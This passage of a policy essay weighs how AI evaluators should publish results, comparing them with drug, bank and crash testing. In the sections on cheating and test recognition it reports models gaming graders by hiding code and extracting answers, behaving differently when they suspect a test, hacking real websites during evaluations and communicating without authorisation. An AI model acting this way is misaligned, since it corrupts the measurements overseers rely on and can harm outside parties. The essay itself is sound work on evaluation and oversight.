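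Drug regulators can usually remove a manufacturing detail and still publish the evidence that a drug failed, but in the cryptography case the evidence is the method itself. Even a general statement may help an attacker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign laboratory that reads this learns that the problem is worth using its own computing power on.

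Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Her argument is still plausible, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other. Supporters of a pause could reply that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made, and that a pause gives everyone else time to switch encryption methods. Their argument is good only if foreign laboratories are far behind.

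The deadline for releasing a method needs to change. A deadline suits a fault that one developer can fix, but here thousands of organisations have to act. An evaluator could publish the warning at once and hold back the method until the most important systems have switched. Meanwhile, independent cryptographers could check the finding in confidence and say publicly whether they agree.

### Models that nobody can buy

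If a carmaker won't cooperate, crash testers can buy the car from a dealer. Evaluators have no such option for Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used the model heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release.

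A tester who buys access to a model may not always be testing that model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A customer who tested Fable 5's hacking skills would have partly measured Opus 4.8's.

A model can also harm outsiders without going on sale, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype did in the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had since quarantined the internal research model at the centre of the incident. He added that, according to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it.

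The comparison with drugs is also weaker for unreleased models. The FDA can demand trial results because a company needs its permission to sell a drug, but a similar rule for AI would not apply to a developer that never sells its model. Bank supervision is a better guide because examiners can inspect a bank's internal operations as well as the products it offers customers.

If a rule allows secrecy until release, a result for a model like Model 2 can stay secret forever. The period of secrecy could instead start when a company begins to rely on a model internally, and end on a fixed date. The rule would need a threshold for reliance, based on measures such as how many staff use the model and which company systems it can change. Otherwise evaluators would have to report even on experiments abandoned after a day.

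Tests of AI models can also hurt bystanders, which is unlikely in a crash laboratory. Thezvi notes that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access during evaluations, and that models hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic had not answered. An evaluator might want to keep an accident like this quiet, so a duty to publish should cover the evaluator's own accidents as well as the developer's.

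### How should evaluators count cheating?

Bank supervisors and crash testers choose their units of measurement in advance, and their results seldom depend on guessing what the test subject was trying to do. METR had to make that kind of judgement in June 2026, because its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks depended on how METR counted cheating. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed how METR would mark the final one. The estimate also had very wide margins of error.

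| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model.

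METR therefore based its overall conclusion, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but readers needed to know how little it depended on METR's own measurement.

Different tests can also give conflicting results, as they did for Model 2. Thezvi reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, equivalent to about a month of progress, but 12.5 percentage points ahead of Mythos 5 on the test of replacing Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 had scored 4.5 points below an earlier version, Mythos Preview, on that test, so it may not track general ability very well.

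These problems make it risky to rank models or allow a release based on one number. They are a weaker reason to withhold results, since METR could publish all three figures. A developer with a veto over publication could do more damage here than in a crash test. It could choose a real result that suited it, approving only the 11-hour figure to make its model look safe or only the 270-hour figure to make it look impressive.

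Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Crash ratings have the same weakness, but buyers at least know that cars have improved when nearly all of them earn five stars. A hacking test that every model passes doesn't show how much more the models could do.

### Models that recognise a test

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines its alignment tests. Thezvi expects it to undermine them more, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned.

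Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test three times out of four. The evaluator will see the shortcut in only 0.5 per cent of test runs. A hospital that reads this figure will face a rate four times as high. The evaluator could correct the figure if it knew how often the model suspected a test, but it can only estimate this from the model's written reasoning, which may not include every suspicion.

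Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary test before release cannot show whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Cars can have this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. AI evaluators can also study behaviour outside the laboratory, but the developer holds most of the records of real use, while the emissions researchers could collect their own data by driving the cars.

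The case for publishing excerpts of a model's reasoning is therefore much stronger than it would seem from the comparison with cars. At a minimum, an evaluator should be free to publish how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. A rival would learn little from either finding about how the developer trained the model.

### Published questions that teach the answers

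A carmaker that prepares for Euro NCAP's published tests usually ends up with a stronger car, but a model trained on published test questions may learn the answers without becoming more capable. Developers can train on the questions by accident, because they gather training text from the web in bulk.

Suppose a model can do half the tasks in a 100-task test. The evaluator publishes 40 of the tasks, and the next model memorises them but doesn't improve in any other way. It will score 70, from the 40 published tasks and half of the other 60. It will still score only 50 per cent on the private tasks, so the evaluator can detect the memorisation by comparing the two groups, as SecureBio does. If the evaluator had published all 100 tasks, the next model could score 100 and nobody could tell how much its abilities had improved.

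Stress tests are the closest comparison, but AI evaluations are easier to game once published. An AI model only needs to have been trained on the questions, while a bank has to change its loans, which costs money and takes time.

The rule on publishing transcripts is affected most, because a transcript contains the question and often much of the solution. Evaluators can still release full transcripts for a few tasks they are ready to retire. They also need to keep the answers hidden from the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol extracted some of them during the test.

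### Models replaced within months

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release a new model, Astra, which had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). METR's report therefore gave customers an up-to-date picture of OpenAI's best announced model for less than ten weeks.

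Delays that are reasonable for drugs and banks would use up most or all of that time. If METR had waited another 120 days, the European Medicines Agency's target for clinical reports, its evaluation would have appeared on 24 October, more than seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The 30 business days in the EU's code of practice would have taken up about six weeks of the 67 days, while the one-week notice period for METR's four-company report would have taken up only a tenth. Averaging results over two years, as the Fed plans to do for each bank, would make little sense for AI because it would combine scores from models several generations apart.

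Developers' own reports also go out of date quickly. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and says a one-month gap now seems long.

A late report can still be useful, depending on what it covers. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, that it was using the same biological safeguards as before, so a report on a fault in Fable 5's safeguards would still have mattered to Fable 5.1's customers. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Evidence about one model can therefore change how people should judge the next. Evaluators should have the shortest wait to publish scores, because scores lose their value fastest.

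### A state with its own uses for a finding

NHTSA has no reason to want a car to stay dangerous. The NSA is in a more awkward position because it protects American communications and is also the country's main code-breaking agency. A weakness in widely used encryption threatens those communications but could also help the NSA break codes.

The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. People in the industry might need security clearances to do such sensitive work. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the agency's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Reuters could not establish whether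 the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

The evidence so far does not show that the NSA has hidden a weakness to exploit it. VandeHei reports that the agency's public warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. But several companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not have been sure of keeping them secret. A right to a first look might give it more choice about whether to disclose future weaknesses.

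The same agency has a hidden role in reviewing models. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet aren't entirely clear. The government could be protecting the public, keeping a capability from China or preserving one for its own use, and these aims would justify different amounts of secrecy.

Governments that stockpiled Tamiflu had good reason to want its trial results published, because they needed to know whether it worked, so being a customer does not by itself make a government secretive. Rivalry with other states gives officials a stronger motive for secrecy. Europe's 2010 bank stress tests are a closer match for frontier model testing than crash tests are, because supervisors had to judge their own governments' debts and the stress tests left out most of the possible losses.

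Officials may still have good reasons to withhold a result, but an agency that could exploit the result should not be the only one to decide. A judge or a congressional committee could see the finding in secret, ask why it is being withheld, and set a date for another review. An allied institute such as UK AISI could check the technical claims, though Britain also has code-breakers who could exploit the result.

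### Differences that are often overstated

Drug applications contain valuable secrets too, although AI developers sometimes treat commercial secrecy as a problem special to AI. The European Medicines Agency still publishes the clinical reports from these applications with few commercial redactions. The comparison supports publishing test results and the reasoning behind a verdict, but not a developer's training methods, because the agency's policy excludes the most sensitive manufacturing files.

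Bad news can cause panic in fields other than AI, too. The Fed publishes stress test results despite the risk of bank runs, though in 2009 it could rely on the Treasury's money. Bank supervisors still keep their ordinary examination reports secret, which is a reason to set publication rules by type of finding.

The December cryptography warning is a small test of the same fear. Reuters reported that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Some investors lost money, but their asset had already carried a risk they didn't know about. The announcement also prompted Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to speed up their move to stronger encryption, although neither the companies nor the government had published the method.
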